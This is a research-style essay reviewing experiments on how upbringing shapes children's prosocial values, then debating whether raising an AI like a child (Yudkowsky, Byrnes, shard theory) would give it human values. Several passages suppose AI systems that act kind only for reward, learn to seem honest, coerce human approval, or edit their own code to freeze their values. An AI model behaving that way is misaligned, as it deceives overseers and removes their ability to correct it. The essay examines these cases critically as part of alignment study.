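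If half of a population received an intervention that raised generosity by a quarter of a standard deviation, this would add only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25², or about 0.016, to a variance of 1. The intervention would account for less than 2 percent of the differences in generosity between people, so the results of this trial and the twin studies are compatible.

To avoid biased answers, the researchers didn't tell the interviewers which children had been offered a mentor, or tell the mentors what the study would measure. The mothers knew whether their child had been offered a mentor, but their ratings showed the smallest benefit, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result. Disappointment might explain some of it, since the control families had also been interested in a mentor and didn't get one. A child who knew this might have trusted people a little less.

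### The mother's example and the mentor's

Mothers who were more prosocial, meaning more inclined to share, trust and be considerate, had more prosocial children. When a mother's score was one standard deviation higher, her child's was 0.26 standard deviations higher on average. Shared genes could produce that correlation, but the mother's score also predicted how much the offer of a mentor helped. Kosse and colleagues estimate that the offer raised a child's score by 0.30 standard deviations if the mother's score was average, by about 0.51 if it was one standard deviation below average, and by 0.09 if it was one above. The offer also helped more when mothers spent less time with their children on activities like conversation and board games.

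So a mentor may mostly supply what a child isn't getting at home. This fits Scarr's idea that extra care matters little once a child has enough, but it also suggests that some ordinary homes don't provide enough.

Kosse and colleagues attribute roughly 40 percent of the effect to the mentors' prosocial example and another 20 percent to more intense contact. These shares are uncertain because the researchers did not assign some children to generous mentors and others to selfish ones. They also measured altruism differently in mothers and mentors. For mothers they used the share of leisure activities that were altruistic (23 percent), and for mentors the share of reasons for joining the programme that were altruistic (71 percent). People who volunteer to look after a child are bound to score high on the second measure.

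Mentors and mothers hardly differed in patience or willingness to take risks, and the programme didn't change either trait in the children. We would expect this if children imitate their mentors, but friendly attention might also make a child kinder without making them more patient.

### Preschool and ideas of fairness

An experiment near Chicago changed what children considered fair without making them more generous. *The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences* (Cappelen, List and colleagues, 2019) studied children from a poor school district. When the children were three or four, a lottery had given some of them a full-day preschool place and given other children's parents a course on teaching their child at home, with payments of up to $7,000 a year for attendance, homework and the child's test results. A control group got neither.

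The researchers tested 302 of the children at ages six to eight. In the first task, each child shared ten coins with another child who had done the same work. On average the children gave away 42 percent of the coins, and neither programme made a detectable difference.

In the other tasks, the child divided stickers between two other children and got none. In one task, the child chose between giving the recipients two stickers each and giving one of them one and the other six, which is unequal but gives out more stickers. In the last two tasks, ten stickers started out unevenly divided because one recipient had won a coin toss or done better in a memory game, and the child could move stickers from one recipient to the other.

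| | Control | Preschool | Parents' course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the split of one and six | 42% | 49% | 57% |
| Average gap left after the coin toss, in stickers | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Average gap left after the memory game, in stickers | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Children who had been to preschool divided stickers more equally, while children whose parents had taken the course were more willing to accept inequality if it meant more stickers in total. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that preschool teachers settle quarrels by having children share and take turns. If so, this supports the content claim, because two well-meant programmes taught children different standards.

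But the evidence is fairly weak. The preschool result only just reached statistical significance when the researchers combined the last two tasks (p = 0.046), and testing several tasks and two programmes gave them several chances to find an effect. They also tested fewer than 40 percent of the original children, though the groups still looked similar. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* reports that Swedish 18-month-olds who attended preschool were more sensitive to unfair outcomes. However, most Swedish children start preschool early, so families who keep a toddler at home may differ in other ways.

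A larger study in Brazil found less evidence of an effect on generosity. In Rio de Janeiro, a lottery decided which children got places in oversubscribed public daycare centres. Cardim, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *Early Education, Preferences, and Decision-Making Abilities*, tested 2,113 of these children nine years later. Winning the lottery had no effect on most of their preferences, including how much they minded having more than another child. But the winners, mainly the girls, were more averse to having less, which is a dislike of inequality rather than generosity. Girls who had won would give up 0.26 tokens to reduce the winnings of a child who had more by one token, compared with 0.13 for girls who had lost.

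The study can't rule out a moderate benefit, because many losers found a daycare place anyway, so winners were only 20 percentage points more likely to attend. If daycare made children 0.25 standard deviations more generous, winners and losers would differ by only about 0.05 standard deviations, which is too little to detect reliably even with 2,113 children.

### Different classmates

In 2007 the government of Delhi required elite private schools to reserve 20 percent of their places for poor children, who paid no fees. Only new classes took in poor pupils, so *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt* (Rao, 2019) could compare rich children who had poor classmates with older ones in the same schools who didn't. It used schools without the quota to allow for the difference in age.

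Having poor classmates made rich pupils more generous and egalitarian, less likely to discriminate against poor children, and more willing to spend time with them. Rao attributes these effects to personal contact between the two groups. The effects on schoolwork were mixed and mostly modest.

A change in surroundings can affect generosity even in comfortable families like these children's, perhaps by providing something that money had kept out of their lives. The main weakness is that the 2,364 pupils came from only 17 schools, four of which were Rao's control schools. If one school had also hired an inspiring head teacher for the younger classes, that could have affected many pupils at once.

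Alan, Baysan and colleagues (2021) tested a programme that taught children to see things from other people's point of view in Turkish elementary schools that had taken in many Syrian refugees. The places where it ran were chosen at random. *Building Social Cohesion in Ethnically Mixed Schools* reports that the programme significantly reduced violence between pupils. According to VoxDev, it also increased altruism, trust, reciprocity and friendships between ethnic groups.

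A drop in fighting is more convincing evidence that children's values have changed than generous choices in a game, since children who have just had lessons in considering others may guess what the adults hope to see. But fighting can also decline without anyone's values changing, because a boy who used to hit back has less reason to do so once his classmates stop hitting him.

### Values, habits or expectations?

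The same problem arises in the other experiments. A child may share more because they care more about the other child, because they have come to expect kindness from people, or because they have learned that adults approve of sharing. Only the first is clearly a change in values, though under the simple model of value learning we would expect children who share for approval to sometimes start sharing for its own sake.

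In the German trial, the effect on trust is mostly a change in what children expect of other people. A child who has spent a year with a reliable student has good reason to think better of strangers, and can do so without caring more about them. The effect on giving is harder to explain that way, because the recipient, a child in Togo, can't return the favour. But an interviewer was running the game, so some children may have wanted to look generous. Researchers could test this by letting children give in secret.

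The sticker tasks come closer to testing whether children follow a standard, since the children neither gained nor lost anything by how they divided the stickers. But when they could give away their own coins, the preschool children gave no more than the control group.

### Do the effects last?

Two years after the mentoring ended, Kosse and colleagues interviewed most of the German children again. The mentored children still scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the control group (uncertainty range about 0.02 to 0.42), so they weren't just trying to please a mentor they saw every week. CrimeSolutions, a site that reviews such programmes, rates the effect as small.

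The control group's scores had meanwhile risen by 0.46 standard deviations, so the mentored children were ahead of the others by roughly a year of ordinary development. This comparison is rough because the second interviews took place at home and used money instead of toys. If children stop growing more prosocial at some age, those who started behind may eventually catch up.

The children are now in their early twenties. Later follow-ups, including ECONtribute's *Mentoring improves educational outcomes for socially disadvantaged children*, have looked at which type of secondary school they attended, which is weak evidence of how generous they are. Good results in childhood also don't guarantee good results later. Kosse and colleagues cite Joan McCord's thirty-year follow-up of a different programme, which found that the programme had done harm.

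The Abecedarian Project in North Carolina provides the only evidence here that follows children into middle age. In the 1970s it randomly assigned babies from poor families to five years of full-day education or to a control group that received only basic support, such as health care. Luo, Hétu and colleagues (2018), in *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later*, had 78 of these children play an ultimatum game when they were 39 to 45 years old. In each round, the participant heard how another player proposed to split $20 and could accept or refuse. If the participant refused, both got nothing.

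Both groups often refused offers of less than half. But those who had received the early education also refused 43 percent of offers of more than half, compared with 4.5 percent in the control group. Luo and colleagues interpret these refusals as enforcing a norm of equality at one's own expense. This isn't quite generosity, because refusing a $12 share also leaves the other player with nothing instead of $8. In a second game, which involved trusting a partner with money, the two groups handed over similar amounts.

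The striking difference comes from just 25 people in one group and 15 in the other, because only some participants received a run of high offers. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that the effects of a year with a mentor would last as long. At eight hours a day, the Abecedarian children could have had nearly 10,000 hours of care and teaching, about a hundred times the hours the German children spent with their mentors.

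## Would raising an AI like a child give it human values?

A year with a friendly student made the German children in the mentoring trial somewhat more generous. Some people hope that kind treatment could do the same for an AI, or even that a good upbringing would be enough to give it human values.

### From Turing's child machine to "raising" AI

The idea of bringing up a machine goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). He suggested that engineers could write a program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educate it. He supposed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, the program would be fairly easy to write, and educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

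Turing proposed that a teacher train the machine with rewards, which make it more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishments, which make it less likely to. But he noticed that these signals carry very little information. A single yes or no can at best halve the number of possibilities, so picking out one rule from a thousand takes about ten of them. A child who had to learn a poem this way would be punished many times. Turing therefore wanted the machine to understand some language as well, so that the teacher could tell it things.

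Turing wanted a machine that could think rather than one that was kind, and many of his successors have the same aim. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist quoted by MIT, calls a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child" the oldest dream in AI. He thinks people are intelligent from the start, rather than blank notebooks, and would give the machine basic models of the world to begin with.

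Other writers focus more on values. Croeser and Eckersley (2019), in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI may become dangerous "because we fail at parenting it". They compare choosing training data or pressing a thumbs-up button to parenting, but don't claim that good parenting would be enough. In *Raising AI*, the computer scientist De Kai tells ordinary users that they are the parents, because AI copies them. *Raising AI by Lowering Expectations*, a critical review of the book, objects that parents control a child's early surroundings and users don't. The review compares the engineers who train a system to its parents, and it compares research scientists to evolution because they determine what kinds of mind are possible.

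The proposal to raise an AI like a child is most plausible for a system that can learn almost anything. Children in different countries come to hold different values, and wealthy pupils in Delhi became more generous when they had poor classmates. If children pick up values from the people around them, much as they pick up a language, a machine that learns as well as a child might pick them up too. Its builders could then teach it kindness by practising it, without having to define it precisely, which nobody can do.

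### The detached lever

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called the idea that raising an AI like a child would give it human values an example of the "detached lever fallacy". The name comes from a television story in which the heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries off the lever that switches this power on and takes it to his own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever does nothing without the machinery it controls. Yudkowsky thinks parenting also depends on machinery, in the child's brain. People notice parenting because it varies from home to home, and overlook the machinery because every child has it.

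His argument rests on three premises:

- A response that depends on the environment needs more inner machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything required to grow fur, plus a way to sense the cold and a connection between the two.
- Parenting works on machinery that evolution built. People tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred because this paid off for their ancestors. A lizard gets nothing out of going to college.
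- An AI without that machinery has nothing for kindness to act on. If it wants only to make paperclips, it will still want only that after a loving childhood.

Yudkowsky concluded that it would be easier to build an AI that is kind whatever happens to it than one that becomes kind if its parents are.

A trait that depends on the environment needs extra machinery in the case of fur, but not in every case. A child born speaking French would need thousands of French words in her genes, while a child who learns whatever language she hears needs only a way of learning it. The second child needs less built in because her surroundings supply the language. One of Yudkowsky's readers similarly objected that a mind that can multiply any two numbers is probably simpler to build than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13. So a general learner could acquire many conditional responses that nobody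 built in, perhaps including a habit of returning kindness.

However, a system can learn what kindness is without wanting to be kind. Suppose a household robot finds only a charged battery rewarding, and its owner charges it whenever it helps the children. The robot will learn to help, and by watching the family it may also learn a great deal about what people consider kind. But once it can reach the wall socket by itself, it no longer needs to help to get charged. It will eventually stop helping unless its design turns useful habits into lasting goals, and its owners can't add that feature by treating it kindly. Yudkowsky made much the same point to another reader, saying that upbringing will shape the grown AI in whatever way its programmers designed the young AI to be shaped by it.

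There is good evidence that the effect of parenting depends on what the child is already like, since Kochanska's fearful and bold toddlers responded differently to gentle discipline. Yudkowsky's examples are less convincing. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of languages without a proper grammar turn it into a language that has one, so they clearly do more than copy, but this concerns grammar rather than kindness. He also points out that Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers, but this doesn't show that selflessness can't be taught, since Soviet children could also see how the adults around them really behaved.

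### Apes raised as children

One way to separate the effects of upbringing from those of inherited biology is to give an animal of another species a human upbringing. In 1931 the psychologist Winthrop Kellogg and his wife Luella took in Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their son Donald, who was ten months old when she arrived. Benjamin and Bruce (1982), in *From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin*, suspect that Kellogg got the idea from an article about the "wolf children" of India, whose story was probably a hoax. Kellogg thought such children behaved like animals because their surroundings had taught them to. He couldn't test this by leaving a child in the jungle, so he raised a chimpanzee in a human home instead.

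The Kelloggs dressed the chimpanzee Gua, talked to her, sat her in a high chair and never treated her as a pet. *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) reports that she learned to walk upright, eat with a spoon, drink from a glass and kiss people for forgiveness. She was more obedient than their son Donald and better at announcing when she needed the toilet. The phrases she responded to contained 95 different words, compared with 107 for Donald, although the Kelloggs doubted that either of them understood the longer phrases word by word.

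But Gua never learned to speak. She kept biting and chewing whatever she could find, many of her emotional reactions remained unlike a child's, and she imitated less than Donald did. In his fourteenth month, Donald even began asking for oranges by imitating her food bark.

Gua also seemed concerned for Donald, or at least attached to him. When he cried she ran to him, and if somebody was carrying him at the time, she would often slap that person. But the Kelloggs mention that young chimpanzees in cages show similar affection for each other, so the home may have determined whom Gua was fond of without creating her capacity for fondness.

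The Kelloggs stressed how much the home had influenced Gua. They credited it with many of the ways she resembled a child or was ahead of one, but couldn't trace to it any of the ways she fell short. This fits Yudkowsky's view quite well, since the home brought out abilities that a chimpanzee already had the means to develop. Still, Gua was only one ape, and she had spent her first months in a cage with her mother. The Kelloggs wished they had started with an animal no more than a month old.

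Keith and Catherine Hayes adopted a chimpanzee called Viki when she was a few days old, and she learned to say four words: "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up". She also made the food bark that chimpanzees make, which, according to ePsych's *The food bark*, she had presumably never heard from her human parents. Chimpanzees have done much better with sign language. *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* describes Tatu, who from three days old lived like a middle-class American child among people who used only sign language around her. She knew about 135 signs at five and 215 at 43. Chimpanzees' difficulty with speech must therefore be partly vocal. But when researchers analysed the signing of Nim, a chimpanzee raised by people from two weeks old, they found no evidence of grammar.

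None of these projects set out to measure values. Chimpanzees are also an imperfect stand-in for an AI, because their own drives may compete with what a human home teaches, and a system without such drives might be easier to mould. But a young chimpanzee also has social drives that help parents teach it. Gua wanted company so badly that being left alone seemed to be the worst punishment for her. If a human home leaves such a close relative largely a chimpanzee, it is hard to see why it would do more for a machine that doesn't mind being alone.

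### Wolves raised like dogs

Wolves and dogs make a closer comparison. For *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation* (2022), Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues hand-raised 10 wolves and 12 sled dogs in the same way from the age of ten days, with people present around the clock for the first two months. At 23 weeks, they tested the animals with a version of the Strange Situation, which measures attachment in babies. Both species preferred a woman who had raised them over a stranger. The wolves were more stressed than the dogs, but they were less stressed when she was in the room. Hansen Wheat and colleagues conclude that the ability to become attached to people is older than domestication.

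Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023) dispute this in *Comment on "Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation"*. The animals already knew the test room, which may have made the test too mild to bring out attachment. They had also shared a team of caregivers instead of having one each. The wolves were afraid of strangers, which could explain their preference for the familiar woman. They also tended to follow the stranger out of the room even when the familiar woman stayed.

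In an earlier experiment in Budapest, each wolf had grown up in the home of its own foster parent. *Differences in greeting behaviour towards humans with varying levels of familiarity* reports that at 16 weeks only the dog puppies met the criteria for attachment. But in *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*, Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020) found that adult hand-reared wolves were more stressed when their handler left than when a stranger did. Gácsi and colleagues accept that hand-raised wolves bond with their caregivers, so the dispute is mainly over whether that bond amounts to attachment.

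Researchers agree more about other differences between dogs and wolves. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* cites studies in which dogs looked at people more than wolves did, including one in which the wolves had much more human contact than the dogs. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* reports that eight-week-old wolves struggled and bit their handler more than dogs of the same age. Domestication has apparently changed the inherited traits that a human upbringing acts on.

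Wolves live in packs and already bond with each other, so their fondness for the people who raise them doesn't show that upbringing can work without suitable drives. Lenkei and colleagues suggest that early domestication redirected this ability to bond towards humans. *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* proposes that dogs' cooperation with people grew out of wolves' cooperation with each other.

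### Does a childhood presuppose motives?

In 2023 the AI researcher Scott Viteri argued that nurture matters more than nature for a sufficiently capable AI. He used "nature" to mean the hardware, the network's general design and the basic method of adjusting it to reduce its errors, and "nurture" to mean the training data and training procedure. He pointed out that accurate image-recognition networks tend to form the same internal features, such as curve detectors. He thought values might converge too, because they are made of concepts. He suggested that even octopuses would need fairly human values by the time they could build advanced AI, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on an enormous scale. This didn't reassure him about safety, because he expected AI to become powerful before it became wise.

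Steven Byrnes replied that Viteri hadn't specified what kind of thing was being raised. A rock in a loving family just sits there. Byrnes then imagined an AI that wanders around the family's house until it finds a chessboard, and spends the next ten years playing chess against itself. Children play with each other mostly because they want to. An AI would want to only if its programmers had given it that motive, and without it, growing up in the same home wouldn't give the AI a childhood like a human's.

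Viteri accepted that programmers have to build something in, but thought a little would be enough. He sketched a "kindergarten" where language models exchange useful information and refuse to talk to dishonest ones. Byrnes objected that those models would behave like humans because they had trained on human text, and that the sociopaths he had known communicated as much as anyone. Viteri's kindergarten also has the same weakness as the robot and its battery. A model that is honest only to obtain information has no reason to stay honest once it can get the information another way.

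Byrnes added that an AI copied exactly from a sociopath's brain would grow up to be a sociopath even in a loving family. He based this on research showing that parents have little effect on personality. He put this too strongly, since in Hyde's study of adopted toddlers, those whose adoptive mothers praised them more became less callous. But Byrnes needs only the weaker claim that a loving home can't guarantee a caring adult, which is surely true.

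Part of the disagreement is about what counts as nurture. Viteri counts the training procedure as nurture, and this can include the reward function, which scores what happens to the system. In a child, the reward function corresponds to what the child finds rewarding, which Byrnes treats as nature. Nurture may well matter most under Viteri's definition, but that definition covers much more than what parents provide. Both agree that an AI that ran on the same algorithms as a child's brain and grew up in a loving family would have had a humanlike childhood.

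### Learning from human text

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 as though programmers would have to craft each humanlike response deliberately or do without it. Language models have since acquired many such responses by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing. They tend to answer a friendly message in a friendly tone because the people who wrote the text usually did. Kindness can therefore affect how a model responds, even though evolution never shaped the model directly, because the model has learned to imitate behavior that human drives produced.

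Training a model only to predict what people say differs from raising a child. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, whereas the model produces those words where a person would say them. Byrnes argues that if engineers gave such a model an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it doesn't help predict what other people say.

He also used an example to show that prediction is not a motive in the ordinary sense. Suppose that in the training text the letter A is followed 99.9 percent of the time by B and then ten random letters, and 0.1 percent of the time by a long row of Cs. A system that wanted predictable text would choose C, because everything after it is easy to guess. A model trained on this text will nearly always produce B, even though the letters after it are hard to guess, because it has learned to match the text.

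The models also need far more data than a child does. The psychologist Laura Schulz, quoted by MIT, compares the data behind GPT-4 to the population of Tokyo, and what a child receives to the people in one room. That text includes plenty of cruelty, and a model learns to continue cruel writing as well as kind writing. Croeser and Eckersley compare Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that became openly racist on Twitter, to children who absorb the prejudices around them.

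After a language model's initial training, developers usually train it further, for example by having people rate its answers. This stage is more like an upbringing than the initial training is, because approval and disapproval act on responses the model can already give and can make the kind ones more common. Raising an AI makes more sense for such a system than for a machine that starts out like Turing's blank notebook.

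But approval may not affect a model the way it affects a child. A small girl enjoys her father's smile and usually loves him, whereas a rating only has to make some answers more likely than others. A model that gives kind answers may have acquired a lasting goal of helping people, or only a habit of writing what raters like. The same doubt applied to the German children who gave away toys while an interviewer watched. Pleasant conversations can't show which of the two the model has acquired. A more informative test would be to see what it does when it could gain by being unkind and has no reason to expect that anyone will find out.

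## Would an AI with humanlike drives also need a humanlike childhood?

A robot that helps children only to get its battery charged has no social drive for a good upbringing to shape. If engineers could supply one by copying human social instincts into a machine, the machine would most likely be a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns and forms motives by the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. Nobody has built one, so what researchers say about its childhood is theoretical, and the tests come from people, animals and a few small simulated agents.

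### Drives first, then a family

In 2017 Jilk and colleagues argued that if engineers imitate the brain, they can reason about the resulting AI much as they would about a person. They proposed to find out how human social drives work, install them, and then raise the AI in a loving human family. Installing the drives first avoids the detached lever problem, because the family's kindness would have drives to act on. They also thought that drives to interact with others might be essential for the system to become intelligent.

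*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says such designs are attractive because engineers could use what people already know about human drives to anticipate dangers and plan the training. It also mentions the drawback that a system that only resembles a brain may lack safeguards an exact copy would have.

Steven Byrnes has spent years studying the innate human drives. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains that he divides the brain into a steering system, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains these drives, and a learning system, which acquires everything else. An adult's learning system is far too complicated for anyone to understand directly, so Byrnes would work out the drives, edit them, and let the AI learn the rest.

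In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes concentrates on two drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" does the same when the friend is thinking about you, so it makes people want others to like them and, in time, take pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes wants both, because an AI with only the first might decide that everyone should be on a heroin drip. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's pain or pick fights. None of this is ready to build into an AI yet, and in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he reports good progress but says much more work remains.

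Byrnes expects an AI to develop prosocial values if it has suitable social instincts and life experience. In the January 2026 revision of his series on brain-like AGI, he writes that growing up in a loving family would probably provide suitable experience, but he doubts that it is necessary, practical or the best choice.

One of Jilk's co-authors has since become more pessimistic, arguing that the instincts are hard to copy and that even people who have them can behave terribly outside the society that normally restrains them. Many people who took part in genocides were not psychopaths. Some persuaded themselves that the victims weren't really human, and others went along because they feared for their own families. Presumably many of them had ordinary childhoods too. So even a perfect copy of human drives and a human upbringing would at best make an AI as trustworthy as a person in its position,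 and it could have far more power than anyone has ever had.

### The same drives in a different life

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to argue that an AI with humanlike drives would be safe. If the AI were within the normal human range in every respect, engineers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. If it differed in some respects, they would need to know how instincts and experience combine to produce moral feelings, which nobody knows yet.

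A humanlike childhood is worth wanting because it would keep one more part of the AI's development within the human range. But the AI would still differ from a child in other ways. It might have no body, ten times as many simulated neurons as a person, and only a rough copy of human drives. A toddler depends on her parents for food and can't understand most of what they say to each other. An AI that had read a library's worth of text before meeting its family would experience the same home differently.

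An AI's design could also supply some of what a childhood provides. Byrnes thinks people have inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking, which help determine whom they sympathise with. An AI with detectors that were too narrow might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, while one with detectors that were too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. A chick may imprint on a box, but engineers could use existing software to recognise human faces and speech, so that an AI's drives would respond to people from the start.

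The simulated chicks are a reason to be cautious about this. Some of them learned to pursue something slightly different from the right object, even though the reward was for exactly that object. With good detectors, the reward comes at the right moments, but the AI could still learn to want something that merely tends to accompany happy people.

### Values as a history of rewards

How much childhood matters also depends on how drives turn into values. In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which holds that a person's values are a collection of learned tendencies, or "shards", each active in certain situations and shaped over a lifetime by simple inborn rewards. They argued that genes can't directly attach fear to the idea of death because each brain learns that idea for itself and stores it in a slightly different place. On this view, two AIs with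 identical drives could develop different values if they were rewarded in different situations.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that this was close to a blank slate theory. Twin studies find that political, religious and moral values are all partly heritable, and that the family home usually explains much less. He also pointed out that the heritability of many traits rises with age. He would expect it to fall if genes only set up a few crude rewards before birth and experience did the rest. He replied that genes build hands and immune systems through processes too complicated for anyone to follow, so our failure to imagine how they could build a fear of death doesn't show that they can't.

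The objection surprised Pope because his own rough guess was that genes explain about half of the differences in people's values. He said shard theory concerns how genes influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much. Turner agreed that evolution has made people good at avoiding death. He denied only that genes can specify a circuit that activates when, and only when, someone thinks about death.

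Byrnes, whose picture of the brain influenced shard theory, explained why heritability rises with age. In his example, a girl named Alice has genes that give her a taste for authoritarian ideas, but she grows up without hearing any, so she isn't an authoritarian child. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and when she comes across such ideas, they appeal to her. People with similar innate rewards may need years to find the beliefs and ways of living that suit them, so genetic differences show more clearly later in life. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes therefore holds both that genes strongly predict personality and that people learn their goals from rewards.

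This answers most of Miller's objection. A heritability estimate can't show whether genes specify a value or only the rewards from which a person learns it. His point about age still counts against any version of shard theory in which the first few years fix a person's values for good. But all these estimates come from people who grew up among other people, so they can't show what values the same rewards would produce in an AI trained in a data centre.

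### Can adult life undo a childhood?

Alice's story suggests that an AI's childhood might hardly matter. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its builders released it, as people do after they leave home. Parents can often control how a boy behaves while he lives with them, but after years in a distant city, he may find that other habits and beliefs suit him better. Byrnes therefore suggests, as a first approximation, that engineers who want an AI to stay good for a long time should ignore its childhood, because its drives and the world it lives in will determine what it becomes.

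He then gives several reasons why this is too simple. People from very different cultures end up with different ideas of a good life, and children from the worst orphanages suffered lasting harm. Everyone might settle into whatever culture suited them best if they had unlimited time, but nobody does. An AI might also do something irreversible while it still had its childhood desires.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of childhood's remaining influence fades with every five years of adult experience. Only 6 percent of the influence would be left after 20 years, so a study of middle-aged adults would probably detect no effect. But 87 percent would be left after one year, and if an AI makes its most important decision in that first year, its upbringing could matter a great deal.

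The AI might also stop its own values from changing. Unlike a human adult, who can't rewrite her own brainstem, it could perhaps edit its code to make sure it always cared about what it had cared about as a "child". Supporters of shard theory sometimes see this as an opportunity, because engineers who had given the AI good values could let it control its own rewards and trust it to preserve those values. Its early training would then matter more than any human childhood, partly because engineers might be able to read its thoughts and reward the right ones, which no parent can do.

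It isn't clear that engineers should want rewards to keep reshaping an AI's desires. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) explains that this learning continues until the desires match even the reward function's mistakes. If the reward depends on human approval, the AI may learn to force people to approve. Engineers could prevent this by ending the learning early, but the AI would still discover new things about the world, and its old desires might no longer mean what they once did. Byrnes has not resolved this dilemma. Until someone does, nobody can say how long an AI's childhood would influence it, because that depends partly on when its builders stop the learning.

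### Twenty years in a week

Byrnes's practical objection to a family upbringing is that people are too slow. A computer chip switches about ten million times faster than most operations in a neuron. Even if engineers were 10,000 times worse than the brain at doing many things in parallel, a brain-like AGI would still run 1,000 times faster than a person. At that speed, it could get through 20 years of experience in just over a week. Byrnes warns that the true speed could be much lower or higher.

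Conversation with a person can't go 1,000 times faster, so if the AI needs thousands of hours of it, those hours will take up nearly all of the training time. Engineers could save time by running many copies of the AI at once, each talking to a different person, and then merging what the copies learned. Byrnes thinks this might teach the AI almost as much as having the same conversations one after another. The table shows how long the live conversations would take if people talked to the AI day and night.

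| Live contact | One copy | 100 copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| 92 hours, the average in the German mentoring trial | 4 days | 1 hour |
| 5,000 hours | 7 months | 2 days |
| 20,000 hours, nearly 3 hours a day for 20 years | 2.3 years | 8 days |

Training an AI usually takes more than one attempt. If each attempt involved one copy and 5,000 hours of live contact, 20 attempts would take about 12 years, compared with 5 months for a team that left out the live contact. Byrnes fears that careful teams would lose the race to teams that had persuaded themselves, rightly or wrongly, that their AI didn't need a family.

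Running 100 copies mostly removes this bottleneck, if merging them works. But the AI would then spend 50 hours with each of 100 people instead of 5,000 hours with one, which seems more like a St Petersburg baby home than a family. Even a single copy would need people to talk to it in shifts, since nobody can talk day and night for seven months.

The difference in speed would also affect how responsive people seemed. To an AI running 1,000 times faster than a person, a one-second pause would last nearly 17 minutes, longer than the babies in St Petersburg usually cried before anyone came. Engineers could slow the AI down or pause it during conversations, but this would cause the delays shown in the table.

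Speed also makes adult life less likely to correct a bad childhood. The AI would live through a subjective year in less than nine hours. It could do a great deal of thinking in that time, but it could learn very little from the outside world because so little would have happened there.

One reader of Byrnes's proposal suggested a simulated family that runs as fast as the AI does. Byrnes replied that the point of a family is to provide real people who respond according to their own values, and that engineers who could simulate such people would already have solved the problem. Simpler characters might still teach an AI to take turns and help others reach their goals, but the AI could also learn odd lessons from them that don't apply to people.

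### Could it learn by watching?

Byrnes would rather have the AI learn mostly by watching people, for example in online videos, which engineers can speed up. He thinks Western parents overrate deliberate teaching. The anthropologist David Lancy has found that direct teaching is rare in most cultures, and that adults use it mainly to manage children's behavior.

Videos would also give engineers control that parents lack. People tend to imitate those they admire and adopt their values, and a father can't stop his son from admiring the most violent boy in the class. Engineers might be able to choose whom the AI admires by labelling the people in the videos or adjusting how it feels about them.

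Lancy's evidence supports this plan less than it seems to, because children whom nobody formally teaches still live among people who laugh at them, feed them and tell them off. They may not need lessons, but that doesn't show they can do without interaction. Harlow's caged monkeys are more relevant, since seeing and hearing other monkeys without touching them was not enough for normal development. However, an infant monkey has a strong drive to cling, and an AI would have one only if someone built it in.

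*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* accepts part of this objection. Video can trigger Sympathy Reward, because the AI can watch someone being happy or sad, but not Approval Reward, because nobody in the video is thinking about the AI. Byrnes therefore adds conversations with live people, in which someone might set the AI a problem and say "great!" when it finds the answer. He doesn't estimate how many hours this would take. In the German trial, 92 hours with a mentor made a measurable difference to children, but those children already had families.

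Another problem with approval from live people is that an AI that wants it may learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest. Byrnes compares two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine expert. Bob's friends may admire wine experts, or Bob may love wine and come to admire others who do. Byrnes thinks the second route is safer for AI. An AI that hated being confused might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. If he is right, giving an AI a dislike of confusion could be more useful than giving it a warm and approving family. The only evidence he offers is that he seems to have become so scrupulous this way himself.

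### Which parts of a childhood might it need?

A childhood combines several things that an AI's builders could provide separately. The table lists five of them, with a verdict on each. The middle column is based on studies of people and animals, though most of these studies measured social behaviour rather than values, and the last column is inference.

| Ingredient | For a child | For a brain-like AGI |
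|---|---|---|
| Responsive care | Necessary, but it need not come from parents | Probably needed in some form |
| Stable partners | Probably necessary, but many people can fill the role | Unknown |
| Peers | Replaceable in early childhood, unknown later | Unknown |
| Suitable timing | Unknown for values | The order of experiences may matter, but age need not |
| A culture to absorb | Necessary for particular values, unknown for caring about others at all | Needed, and the easiest to supply |

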